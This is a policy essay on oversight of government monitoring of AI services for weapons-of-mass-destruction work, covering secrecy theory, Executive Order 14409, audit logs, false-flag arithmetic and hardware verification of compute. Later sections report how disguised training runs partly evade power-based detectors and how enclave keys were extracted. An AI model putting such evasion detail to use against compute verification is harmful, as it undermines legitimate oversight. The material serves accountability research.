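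An expiry date forces officials to explain again why they need the monitoring. Section 702 certifications last at most a year, which seems a reasonable limit for AI monitoring too, given how much models change in that time. The expiry date should also apply to data already collected, because people gain very little from an end to collection if the agency keeps their conversations indefinitely. Emergency monitoring should expire after a few days, which would be long enough to find a judge.

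Lawful research is the hardest matter to write rules for, because most of the people who know a lot about dangerous pathogens are trying to stop them. An authorisation can forbid analysts to open a file on someone because of a scientific topic alone, and require another fact, such as a stated wish to hurt people or an attempt to buy a controlled ingredient under a false name. FISA similarly forbids the FISC to treat a US person as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech. Analysts could also check a flagged account against the laboratories that the government licenses to handle dangerous agents, without telling the researcher's employer, since even an inquiry can damage a career. A licence should lower suspicion but not rule anyone out. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist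 at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

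## Deciding what to keep secret and what to publish

Careful authorisation does little for the public if nobody outside the agency knows about it. For each part of a monitoring programme, officials have to decide whether to publish it, show it only to people with security clearances, or keep it inside the agency. Their incentives favour secrecy, because they may be blamed for an attack if they publish too much but are rarely penalised for classifying too much.

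### Publicity about the secrecy itself

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy" that the conflict over state secrets arises within democracy itself. Citizens need to know what officials do to hold them responsible. But they may also want policies that work only in secret. For example, they can't debate the details of a plan to catch someone growing anthrax without warning the suspect.

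Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two justifications for secrecy in Thompson's essay. One is that the policy requires it. The other is that officials are open about the secrecy, so citizens know what kind of information the government is hiding but not its content.

Requiring secrecy to be necessary is, by itself, a weak limit on it. According to an essay on the Blog of the APA (2026), a philosophy site, weighing security against accountability often ends in deadlock unless people accept some level of danger above which security takes priority. The danger from weapons of mass destruction would exceed almost any such level, so an official could use necessity to justify hiding everything.

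Openness about secrecy requires more of officials. Thompson and Amy Gutmann's rule is that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens can then judge the policy in advance and the details afterwards. Under this rule, a government would announce that it monitors AI services for signs of WMD work and state the law and limits that apply, but it wouldn't say whose accounts it reads.

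The main objection, from Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), is that explaining why something is secret can give the secret away. Some secrets only work if the government refuses to confirm that they exist. Because the executive knows most about the likely harm, it ends up deciding how much explanation is safe, and it can then offer none, or reasons too general to be useful. Sagar's example is the US intelligence budget. For decades the government refused to publish even the total, and a former CIA director told Congress that a single figure would start a debate that would soon expose the details. Pozen notes in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that Thompson conceded part of the point, accepting that some policies "require obscurity".

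The budget example has since become weaker, because a 2007 law made the government publish the total and doing so hasn't forced it to reveal the details. Sagar's argument is stronger for narrower secrets. A competent weapons scientist would learn very little from an announcement that the government looks for weapons work on the big AI services, since Anthropic has already publicly described its nuclear classifier. But if an agency announced that it could read the traffic of one particular foreign provider, its targets would leave that provider within days.

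### Overseers who work in secret

Sagar doubts that oversight by legislators and judges can make up for the public's inability to see what is kept secret. The executive controls what these overseers see, and most members of the Senate intelligence committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. Courts usually accept an agency's prediction that disclosure would do harm.

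Better access rules and specialist courts might fix those defects, so Sagar puts more weight on a different argument. Members of an ordinary committee behave well partly because any of them can tell the public what the others are doing, but members of a secret committee can't, so the majority decides what stays hidden. A majority from the president's party may protect him, a hostile one may suppress or release information for its own advantage, and citizens can't tell which is happening. Sagar adds in *Trump says that classified leaks are devastating America* (The Monkey Cage, 2017) that overseers in Congress almost always disagree about whether anyone did wrong, so the public has to choose whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

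Pozen argues that the group of people who know a secret should be diverse, even if it has to be small. A judge, a legislator from the other party and a lawyer from another department have different duties and careers to protect. They make it harder for one agency to act on a bad idea, even if the public never hears about the idea. Sagar accepts that secret oversight may sometimes work, but says citizens won't know when it does.

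Both can be right, because Pozen describes how well overseers perform and Sagar asks why anyone should trust them. A government could help the public judge the overseers by publishing facts about them that reveal nothing about suspects, such as whether their decisions were unanimous and how often an agency refused them a document. A citizen who learned that three members had dissented and that the agency had withheld forty files would still not know who was right, but would have a reason to press for an answer.

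### Shallow and deep secrets

Pozen also distinguishes secrets by whether outsiders know that they exist. If the public knows that the NSA has a classified test for AI models but hasn't seen the questions, the test is a shallow secret. If only a few like-minded officials know that the NSA is testing models at all, the testing is a deep secret. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out.

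Deep secrets disable most of the usual checks. People can't request records under the Freedom of Information Act without describing them, or sue without knowing what to sue over. Officials who hide a programme from everyone else also get no outside criticism, and may convince one another that it works. They never have to give reasons. Pozen points out that, paradoxically, the best justification for a deep secret is that justifying it to others would destroy it.

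Deep secrecy preserves surprise and denies adversaries small facts that they could piece together into a larger picture. Pozen doubts that these advantages often justify it, but he lists conditions that make hiding a policy's existence less objectionable: the officials have clear legal authority, there is a crisis, the aim is narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would do severe harm, and the officials acknowledge what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. A two-week search for a group believed to have a dangerous pathogen could meet all of these conditions, but a permanent programme of reading chatbot conversations couldn't, because a crisis doesn't last for years and the programme's aim is bound to be controversial.

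A shallow secret can still conceal illegal conduct. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to this problem. People may know that an agency is hiding something but be unable to find out that it's breaking the law, so someone outside the agency also has to see what it is hiding.

### A test for each layer

Pozen would have Congress require the executive to publish the types of activity it carries out, its reasons, its procedures and its legal authority, while withholding the specific content. AI monitoring needs a finer division, because a threshold or an error rate is partly policy and partly operational detail. The table covers what to publish and what to withhold at each layer of a programme.

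| Layer | Cost of publishing | Cost of secrecy | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Very low, once technical details are removed | Nobody can dispute the government's reading of the law | Publish |
| Existence | Some suspects change services | Nobody knows to ask, sue or complain | Publish in general terms |
| Purpose | Very low | Officials can extend the programme to other crimes unnoticed | Publish |
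| Threshold for covering a model or company | Developers may stay just below the line | Developers can't predict their duties, and officials can play favourites | Publish |
| Threshold for flagging a user | Suspects learn how to word their questions | Nobody outside can tell whether it catches ordinary researchers | Show to cleared reviewers |
| Targets | Suspects escape, and innocent people lose their reputations | People chosen wrongly can't object | Publish totals only |
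| Methods | Evasion, weapons knowledge, developers' trade secrets | Outside experts can't find the flaws | Publish the general kind only |
| Results | Readers learn which model gives the most dangerous help | Nobody can tell whether the programme works | Publish counts and outcomes |
| Error rates | A detailed breakdown shows where detection is weakest | Officials can ignore the harm to innocent people | Publish overall rates |

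The case for publishing is strongest for the law. *The Transparency Tax* (Woods 2018) finds that citizens can demand maximum openness about legal obligations with little downside, and the first reform principle in *Secret Law* (2018) is that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. The Bush administration hid its view that the president could have the NSA monitor Americans in violation of FISA. Publishing that legal argument would have let judges and legislators challenge it while helping terrorists very little. Court rulings are part of the law and should also be published, including a 2026 FISC ruling whose release is overdue.

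Deciding whether to publish thresholds is harder. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that trigger export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the amount of computation or the kinds of ability that bring an AI model under review. De Mooy admits that computation is a crude measure, since developers can keep a training run below the threshold or add dangerous abilities later with little extra computing. But that is a reason to choose a better threshold, since keeping a crude one secret wouldn't improve it.

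The threshold for flagging a user should not be published in full because the indicators can serve as instructions. A beginner can learn what to ask from a list of the questions that worry a nuclear weapons expert. Reviewers with security clearances need the whole list, but the public can see the standard a human analyst must apply before referring anyone to the police.

Officials are tempted to publish results selectively. In 2006, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended President Bush's wiretapping programme as extremely helpful against terrorism but said he couldn't give examples because it was classified. Nobody without a clearance could test this claim. Publishing totals, such as the number of people monitored, would make such claims easier to check, and courts have sometimes insisted on access to them. Mokrosinska describes a 2013 case in which the European Court of Human Rights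 ruled against Serbia after its intelligence agency defied an order to tell a campaign group how many people it had put under electronic surveillance in one year.

An error rate should be published with the volume of traffic scanned. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand sounds accurate, but if it scans ten million conversations a day, it will flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Publishing the overall share of weapons queries that a classifier misses gives a suspect little help, because he doesn't learn whether his own wording would get through. Breaking that share down by weapon or language might tell him.

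Figures that are harmless on their own can reveal secrets when combined. If one small developer reports a single flag in March and a laboratory closes in April, readers may identify the suspect. US law already deals with a similar problem by letting companies report, in broad numerical bands, how many secret surveillance orders they receive. Someone should check proposed disclosures against what is already public, but an agency that cites the risk of combination should have to name the facts that would combine.

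Different layers of information should also stay secret for different lengths of time. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham believed that publicity eventually stops doing harm, but Sagar notes that he admitted defence and foreign affairs hardly allow a time limit. In WMD cases, the name of a cleared suspect or the location of an old tracker may matter little after ten years, whereas a working method for making a pathogen spread more easily will be just as dangerous in fifty. If the whole file had a single declassification date, the method would be released too early or the rest too late.

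### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns cyber capability, a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and does not deal with WMD. But it's a good public example of a government choosing which parts of an AI testing programme to hide.

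The order directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the final decision on each model after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. A developer can ask the government whether a model it's still building will be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later. Developers and officials choose the partners together.

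Early access is voluntary, but Breaking Defense reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Once a model goes on sale, the agency could presumably test it like any other customer.

The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. Officials keep their powers outside that section, including the export controls they used against Anthropic later the same month.

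Even critics accept some of the reasons for classifying the tests. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, and a high score would then prove very little. The argument for secrecy would be stronger for weapons tests, because a test based on a software flaw becomes fairly harmless once a company fixes the flaw, while human vulnerability to a toxin has no comparable fix.

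Hickok objects to the lack of disclosure and outside oversight around the tests. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, give the GAO a role, or provide access to the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The GAO and inspectors general could still investigate, because an executive order can't remove powers that Congress has given them, but this order doesn't require them to.

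The NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside this arrangement has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. But they do depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

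A developer that disagrees with a decision has no published way to appeal, and the order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and a hearing before a different authority. If the 30 days run out without a decision, she thinks the developer should be free to release the model unless officials can name a legal power to stop it. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and none of these proposals would reveal any test questions.

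Keeping everything inside government also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that collecting sensitive details about many developers' models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The report also leaves Congress to consider whether the law should require testing before release.

### What officials have disclosed since August

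The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and the voluntary framework, which sets out how developers and the government are to work together. Two days later the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal its contents. The order classifies the tests, and the threshold is also classified, but the framework isn't. "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," an official said of unclassified documents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

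Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed at a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. The government would store the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. According to Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026), open-weight models are exempt, although officials told the industry that they might include them later.

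The undefined phrase "national security risks" matters directly for WMD. The order bases coverage on cyber capability, but outsiders can't check whether the framework is limited to that or would also let officials examine a model for biological risks. Officials could resolve this by publishing one sentence that says which risks the framework covers.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The list of trusted partners stayed secret, and companies that weren't invited had to decide whether to take part in a scheme they hadn't seen. By mid-October the government still hadn't released the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling it a de facto licensing system.

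Some of the follow-up to the order has been public, including a binding directive that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 10 June telling civilian agencies how to prioritise security flaws. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for those agencies to follow the order. The framework may contain commercial secrets, which officials should remove before publishing it. But its eligibility rules, time limits and confidentiality duties are ordinary administrative matters, and no official has given a security reason for keeping them secret.

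### The testing centre's silence

The civilian testing centre, CAISI, matters more for WMD risk than the order does, because its work extends beyond cyber capability. It had already stopped publishing its assessments at the administration's request, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

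Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters including bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in.

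The centre could become stronger but less independent. A formal reporting line can have a written rule stating who receives a finding and whether they may change it, but an informal one gives an inspector no rule to check against. The centre could get White House support and keep some independence if it finalised its technical conclusions before sending them to its superiors, and published which models it had tested, for which kinds of risk, and whether the developer had corrected any serious problem. It could publish this without revealing dangerous answers from the models. Until it does, much of the public evidence on whether the newest models help people make biological weapons will come from the companies that sell them.

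## Keeping records that reviewers can check

However much a government publishes, people who later review a monitoring programme can check only what its staff and software recorded at the time. If an analyst reads a chemist's conversations, finds nothing and leaves no record, inspectors won't know to ask why the analyst read them. An agency can avoid such questions without destroying evidence, by building a system that never records any. The officials who authorise the monitoring should therefore decide what the system will log before anyone switches it on.

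### What to log for each flag

A useful log follows each flag from the rule that produced it to the deletion of the data.

| Entry | What it should contain | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The rule or classifier that fired, with its version and threshold | Whether the authorisation covered it, and whether anyone loosened it |
| Data seen | Each message or file that someone opened, and its date | Whether the search went further than the flag justified |
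| Reader | The analyst, or the AI model with its version and instructions | Who had access, and who was responsible |
| Reason | The facts that justified looking, beyond a scientific topic | Whether the reason was good enough, and came before the search |
| Decision | Dismissal, further monitoring or referral, and who approved it | Whether similar people got similar treatment |
| Sharing | Every recipient, and whether they received a name | Who needs a correction if the flag was wrong |
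| Deletion | The due date, the actual date and any extension | Whether the data and all its copies are gone |

The time of an entry matters as much as its content. A reason written before an analyst opens a conversation is evidence of why they opened it, but a reason written a week later may only reflect what they found. The software can keep the conversation hidden until the analyst enters a reason.

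Dismissed flags need the same entries as those that lead to an investigation. An agency will want good files on its investigations, but most of the people a programme wrongs will be among the dismissed flags. Recording these makes the log sensitive, since it then lists innocent people who were once suspected of building weapons. The log can identify each person by a code number, and another office can hold the key. It also shouldn't contain the conversations, because a copy would remain after the agency deleted them elsewhere. Instead it can keep a fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters them. A fingerprint shows which file the analyst opened but not whether it was worth opening, so an inspector general should also see a random sample of dismissed flags, with the full text, before the agency deletes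 it.

### Logs that the agency can't rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. Often, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry from March, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry, and anyone who checks will notice. But an agency with the only copy could alter the March entry and then recompute everything after it. It can't do this undetected if a court, an inspector general or the legislature's auditors receive the latest fingerprint every hour. A full copy outside the agency is safer, provided that the outside body can store it securely, because a fingerprint can't be used to restore a lost log.

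*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a more ambitious version for the court orders that US police use to get customers' data from technology companies. These orders are often secret, and courts often forget to unseal them. In the design, a judge who signs an order also posts a commitment to a public ledger. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, so nobody can read the order inside and the judge can't later substitute a different one. The police then post a commitment to their request for data, with a mathematical proof that reveals only that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Courts can also calculate national totals together without showing one another their files.

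The design would make some real abuses much harder. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have no judge's commitment on the ledger, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof for the company.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what they actually do. If the police send a company a different request from the one they logged, the company can tell the judge. If the police and the company collude, they can leave the ledger empty, and the only remaining safeguard is a trial judge who asks for the paperwork. That safeguard is weak for covert weapons monitoring, which may never lead to a trial. The ledger can also reveal too much. In a quiet district, a record that a judge approved surveillance could alert a criminal gang.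 An intelligence agency would probably have to give its ledger to outsiders with security clearances and publish parts of it later. In 2018, MIT News reported that the system's inventors were still exploring a prototype with federal judges.

### How many flags are false

Reviewers also need the log to work out how often the system is wrong. For rare crimes, it can be wrong surprisingly often even when the detector is good. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI service has one billion users and 100 of them really intend to build a weapon. A detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. Analysts then review every flag, keeping 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

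| Stage | Real intent | No such intent | Share with real intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the detector | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second review | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

The last figure is 81 divided by 1,081. After two stages that both sound very accurate, more than nine in ten of the remaining suspects are innocent, and the screening has missed 19 of the 100 dangerous people.

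The result depends heavily on the number of dangerous users, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, about 45% of the final suspects would be dangerous, and if there were ten, fewer than 1% would be. So when an official says that most of the people a programme refers to the police are dangerous, they are assuming something about how common such people are, and should have to defend that assumption.

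The detector in this example is also more accurate than its error rate of one user in 10,000 suggests. If each user has 100 conversations a year and the errors are independent, it can wrongly flag only about one conversation in a million. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged no harmless conversations in a test with hundreds of cases, but a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would make no mistakes on 300 harmless cases about three times in four.

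At 15 minutes a flag, the second review would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 14 analysts. That is manageable once a year, but if the detector produced as many flags every month, the agency would need nearly 170 analysts. Each analyst would see a true flag about once every eight weeks, among more than a thousand false ones. Analysts doing such work are likely to start closing flags without reading them properly, and reviewers could detect this if the log recorded how long each flag stayed open. Using a language model for the second review instead would take little staff time, but a model that reads the same words as the detector will tend to make the same mistakes, and the review will remove far fewer than 99% of the false flags. The second review needs new information, such as whether the user has tried to buy a controlled ingredient.

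False flags also won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose that half of them fall on 500,000 biologists and chemists whose work involves dangerous agents. The detector would flag one in ten of these researchers, compared with one in 20,000 other users. Researchers who knew this would be much less willing to ask an AI model about their work. Reviewers can measure this imbalance only if analysts record why they dismissed each flag, with a category for legitimate research.

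Even a perfect log can't always show whether a model was right to flag someone. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published in July 2026, points out that when a flagged person never carries out an attack, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else stopped the attack. Weapons cases are slightly easier, because investigators may find an anthrax culture or an illegal purchase, and the log should record what they found. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the person didn't intend an attack.

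### When to reveal a name

An analyst can do much of this work without knowing who the user is. At the first flag, the chance that the user is dangerous is about one in 1,100, so revealing names at that stage would identify 100,000 innocent people along with 90 dangerous ones. After the second review, the chance is about one in 13, which might justify a discreet check of purchase records, but hardly a raid on someone's home. If a third check kept 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, it would leave about 73 dangerous people and 50 innocent ones, raising the chance to nearly 60%. The three stages together would miss 27 of the original 100 dangerous people.

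Some third checks seem to require a name, such as finding out whether the user works at a licensed laboratory. A separate office could hold the names and answer only yes or no, so the analyst would learn whether the user works at one but not who the user is. If a flagged user seems to be days away from releasing a pathogen, analysts shouldn't have to wait for that office's answer, but they should be required to record the emergency and explain it to a reviewer afterwards.

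*Seldom* (2024) proposes a log that would suit these decisions. It describes an anonymity network in which a trusted group of organisations can reveal a user's identity. A ledger records each request from officials, with its reason and outcome but not the user's name, and the public can read the entries after a fixed delay. In the meantime, the operators can release live statistics. The design offers much less protection if the organisations that run the ledger collude to deceive the public.

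Cryptography can also limit what analysts see. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes searches of encrypted bulk data that decrypt only the records of people covered by a warrant, including people investigators can describe but not yet name. Public law would have to set out the procedure itself. This method suits an investigator looking for whoever ordered equipment from three particular suppliers, but not a classifier that has to read everybody's conversations to find the suspicious ones.

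### How language models weaken the rules

Agencies can increasingly use language models to search what they collect, which weakens rules that lawmakers wrote for human analysts. Just Security explains how this happens with data from foreign intelligence surveillance, which includes many Americans' messages. An agency looking for foreign weapons scientists under Section 702 works under the same minimisation rules, though Just Security's argument isn't specific to weapons.

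Agencies must generally delete Americans' unreviewed information after five years unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. The rule has worked partly because writing justifications takes time. A language model can write thousands in an afternoon, and an official who signs them all can keep almost everything while complying with the rule. Analysts may also keep more in case a future model finds connections they missed. To make the rule work again, the log should record who or what drafted each justification and how many the official signed that day. An inspector could then see from the log alone that an official who signed 900 in a morning had not reviewed them properly.

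Intelligence reports mask an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must submit a request, which the agency logs, but a model that reads several reports together may work out who USP1 is without one. A clever analyst can do this too, but not for every report in the database. The agency should therefore save the model's prompts and answers, and treat any answer that identifies a masked person as an unmasking that needs the same written reason and approval as an analyst's request.

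Rules on queries usually take effect when an analyst types in an American's name, email address or phone number. A model can instead find people by the meaning of their messages. Just Security gives the example of asking who is organising a protest, which could return someone who never used the word "protest" and whose name nobody entered. In monitoring for weapons, the equivalent would be asking who seems interested in aerosols. The FBI has already had trouble with simpler filter tools that retrieved messages without logging a query. The rules would work better if they depended on what a search returns, so the log should include the question, every search term the model generated, the documents it opened and the number of Americans whose messages it returned. Counting the Americans would be new, since the NSA has refused even to estimate how many Americans' communications it collects under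 Section 702.

These records must include the model's actual answer, because asking the same question again may produce a different one. They should also list the source documents for each claim. US intelligence standards require reports to identify their sources so that readers can check them, but a model that writes from its general training can't reliably identify its sources. Connecting the model to a fixed set of documents that it must cite may help, but Just Security notes that this method is unproven in this setting and that the government hasn't disclosed whether it uses it.

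An ordinary audit can also miss a false justification. According to Restore the Fourth's *AI Makes Surveillance Simple*, FBI agents can use AI to draft the documents that justify investigations and searches of Section 702 data, and nobody logs the AI's part in them. Justice Department auditors check that a justification exists and that a supervisor approved it, but not whether the facts in it are true. Restore the Fourth campaigns against this kind of surveillance, and its paper relies mostly on published rules and a Cato Institute analysis, so it is better evidence of what the rules allow than of what agents do. The gap it describes would be easy to close if the FBI kept the model's draft with the agent's final version and auditors checked a sample of the facts against the original sources.

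Just Security wants Congress to make agencies show that the rules on retention, masking and queries still work when agencies use AI models. This requirement would have to be in a statute, because a president can easily rescind executive policies, as happened to the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. The need is greatest for collection under Executive Order 12333, which courts normally don't review.

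### Checking compute without reading it

A government that wants to know how a data centre uses its chips could demand to see everything on them, including customers' messages and trade secrets. Researchers are looking for ways to check chip use while revealing less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that designers could build into the chips. A meter on the chip counts its operations, and the chip signs the total with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm that the total came from that chip and that nobody changed it. The total shows whether a developer has trained a model above a legal size limit, but not what the model is for.

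A chip can also help prove its location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. An owner can delay replies to make the location uncertain, but a regulator can then assume the worst. A more effective trick is to use a private cable that is faster than the ordinary internet, which makes the chip seem closer to a server than it is. Copying the secret key that signs the replies onto another chip would defeat the check entirely.

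The most relevant check for weapons would use a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the owner interfere or the inspector see the data. A developer could use one to prove that its training data left out hazardous material, a check that IFP mentions. But the owner of a data centre can open the machines. SecurityWeek reported that researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory, and could use what they found to undermine Nvidia's protections too. Intel (2025) replied that its enclaves aren't meant to stop such physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's owner, but arms inspections would be needed because the owner isn't trusted.

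Location checks are the closest to widespread use. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to locate exported chips. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that, according to Congressman Bill Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,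 chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act had not yet become law.

Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop checks that rival states could trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

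Inspectors could avoid relying on the chip itself by measuring its electricity use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of current, their program distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The most effective disguise they tried for training mixed small updates to the model into ordinary use, and the program detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

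A meter for a whole building would be easier to install and guard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in power use that large training runs create when thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Runs using the most effective disguise still escaped detection 13% of the time after a full day, but in small experiments that disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93%. The method hasn't been tested in a real data centre, and other work with a regular rhythm could lead inspectors to accuse an honest operator.

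Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a program that compares a chip's activity with recordings of its permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. But when Kimpson added only 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work in the reference recordings, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm. Testing it with ordinary, undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the fault. An agency's logs have the same weakness if somebody can alter the definition of normal activity, so the outside copy should include the thresholds and reference data as well as the flags.

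Power checks also count running a finished model as permitted work. They could help enforce a limit on training, but they wouldn't flag someone who asks an existing model for help with a nerve agent.

All of these tools could give governments too much power. In the 1990s the NSA developed the Clipper chip, which would have let US agencies listen to encrypted calls, but worries about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Whoever issues the licences could use them to shut down a critic's or a competitor's data centre. O'Gara and colleagues suggest requiring several countries to approve any change to the chips' controls, and publishing how the controls work.

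Even a power probe may expose private information, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of models and reconstruct users' text. Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256 of their measurements, and the simulated building meter needed only two readings a second. A rule could set a maximum sampling rate, and an outside engineer could check that the meter complies. O'Gara and colleagues also prefer that chips disclose information only with their owners' knowledge and consent. An agency that secretly measures a data centre's power has neither, so it should log the readings as it would any other search.

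## Review by inspectors general and watchdog boards

Logs like these are useful only if someone outside the programme reads them, and in the United States that is usually an inspector general. Each department likely to monitor AI for weapons work has one, with a staff of auditors, investigators and lawyers who hold security clearances. They can see far more than a journalist or a defence lawyer. But inspectors general work for the same government as the people they inspect, and their main weakness is that the President can dismiss them.

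### How a review works

An inspector general may open a review after an employee complains, at Congress's request, or on their own initiative. The inspector tells the agency which activities and dates the review covers, then asks for records. For AI monitoring, these would include the authorisation, every version of the flagging rules, the log, and the instructions analysts received.

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general a right to their department's records, including classified ones. From 2010 the FBI disputed this right and withheld some wiretap and grand jury material from the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2015 the department's lawyers partly sided with the FBI. Congress responded in 2016 with a law that gives inspectors general access unless another statute expressly limits it.

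An agency can still delay a review by being slow to give the inspector's staff access to a compartment, a set of secrets open only to people on a list. In 2006 President Bush refused clearances to a Justice Department ethics office that wanted to examine the lawyers behind his wiretapping programme. The office had to close its inquiry, and reopened it only when he allowed the clearances the following year. The same tactic would work against an inspector general's office, although the ethics office wasn't one.

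Inspectors general can demand documents from outsiders, including AI developers, but most can't force anyone outside the government to testify. An official who resigns can therefore refuse an interview.

When the inspector has a draft, the agency checks it for errors and marks the passages it considers classified. The final report goes to the head of the department and to Congress, with a public version where possible. If the inspector reports something especially serious, the department head must send that report to Congress within seven days and may add comments.

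Inspectors can make recommendations and keep each one open until the agency shows that it has acted. They can't order an agency to stop monitoring someone, and they have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. An agency may offer a memo saying that it has retrained its analysts, but a new sample of flags would be much better evidence because it would show whether the analysts now behave differently.

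### Who can block a review

Department heads generally may not stop an inspector general's review, but Congress made exceptions for departments that handle the most sensitive secrets. An AI monitoring programme would probably involve some departments with an exception and some without.

| Inspector general | Relevant work | Who can block a review on security grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | FBI investigations and searches of collected data | The Attorney General |
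| Defense | NSA interception and model testing | The Secretary of Defense |
| Intelligence community | Programmes under the Director of National Intelligence | The Director of National Intelligence |
| Homeland Security | Chip-smuggling investigations | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
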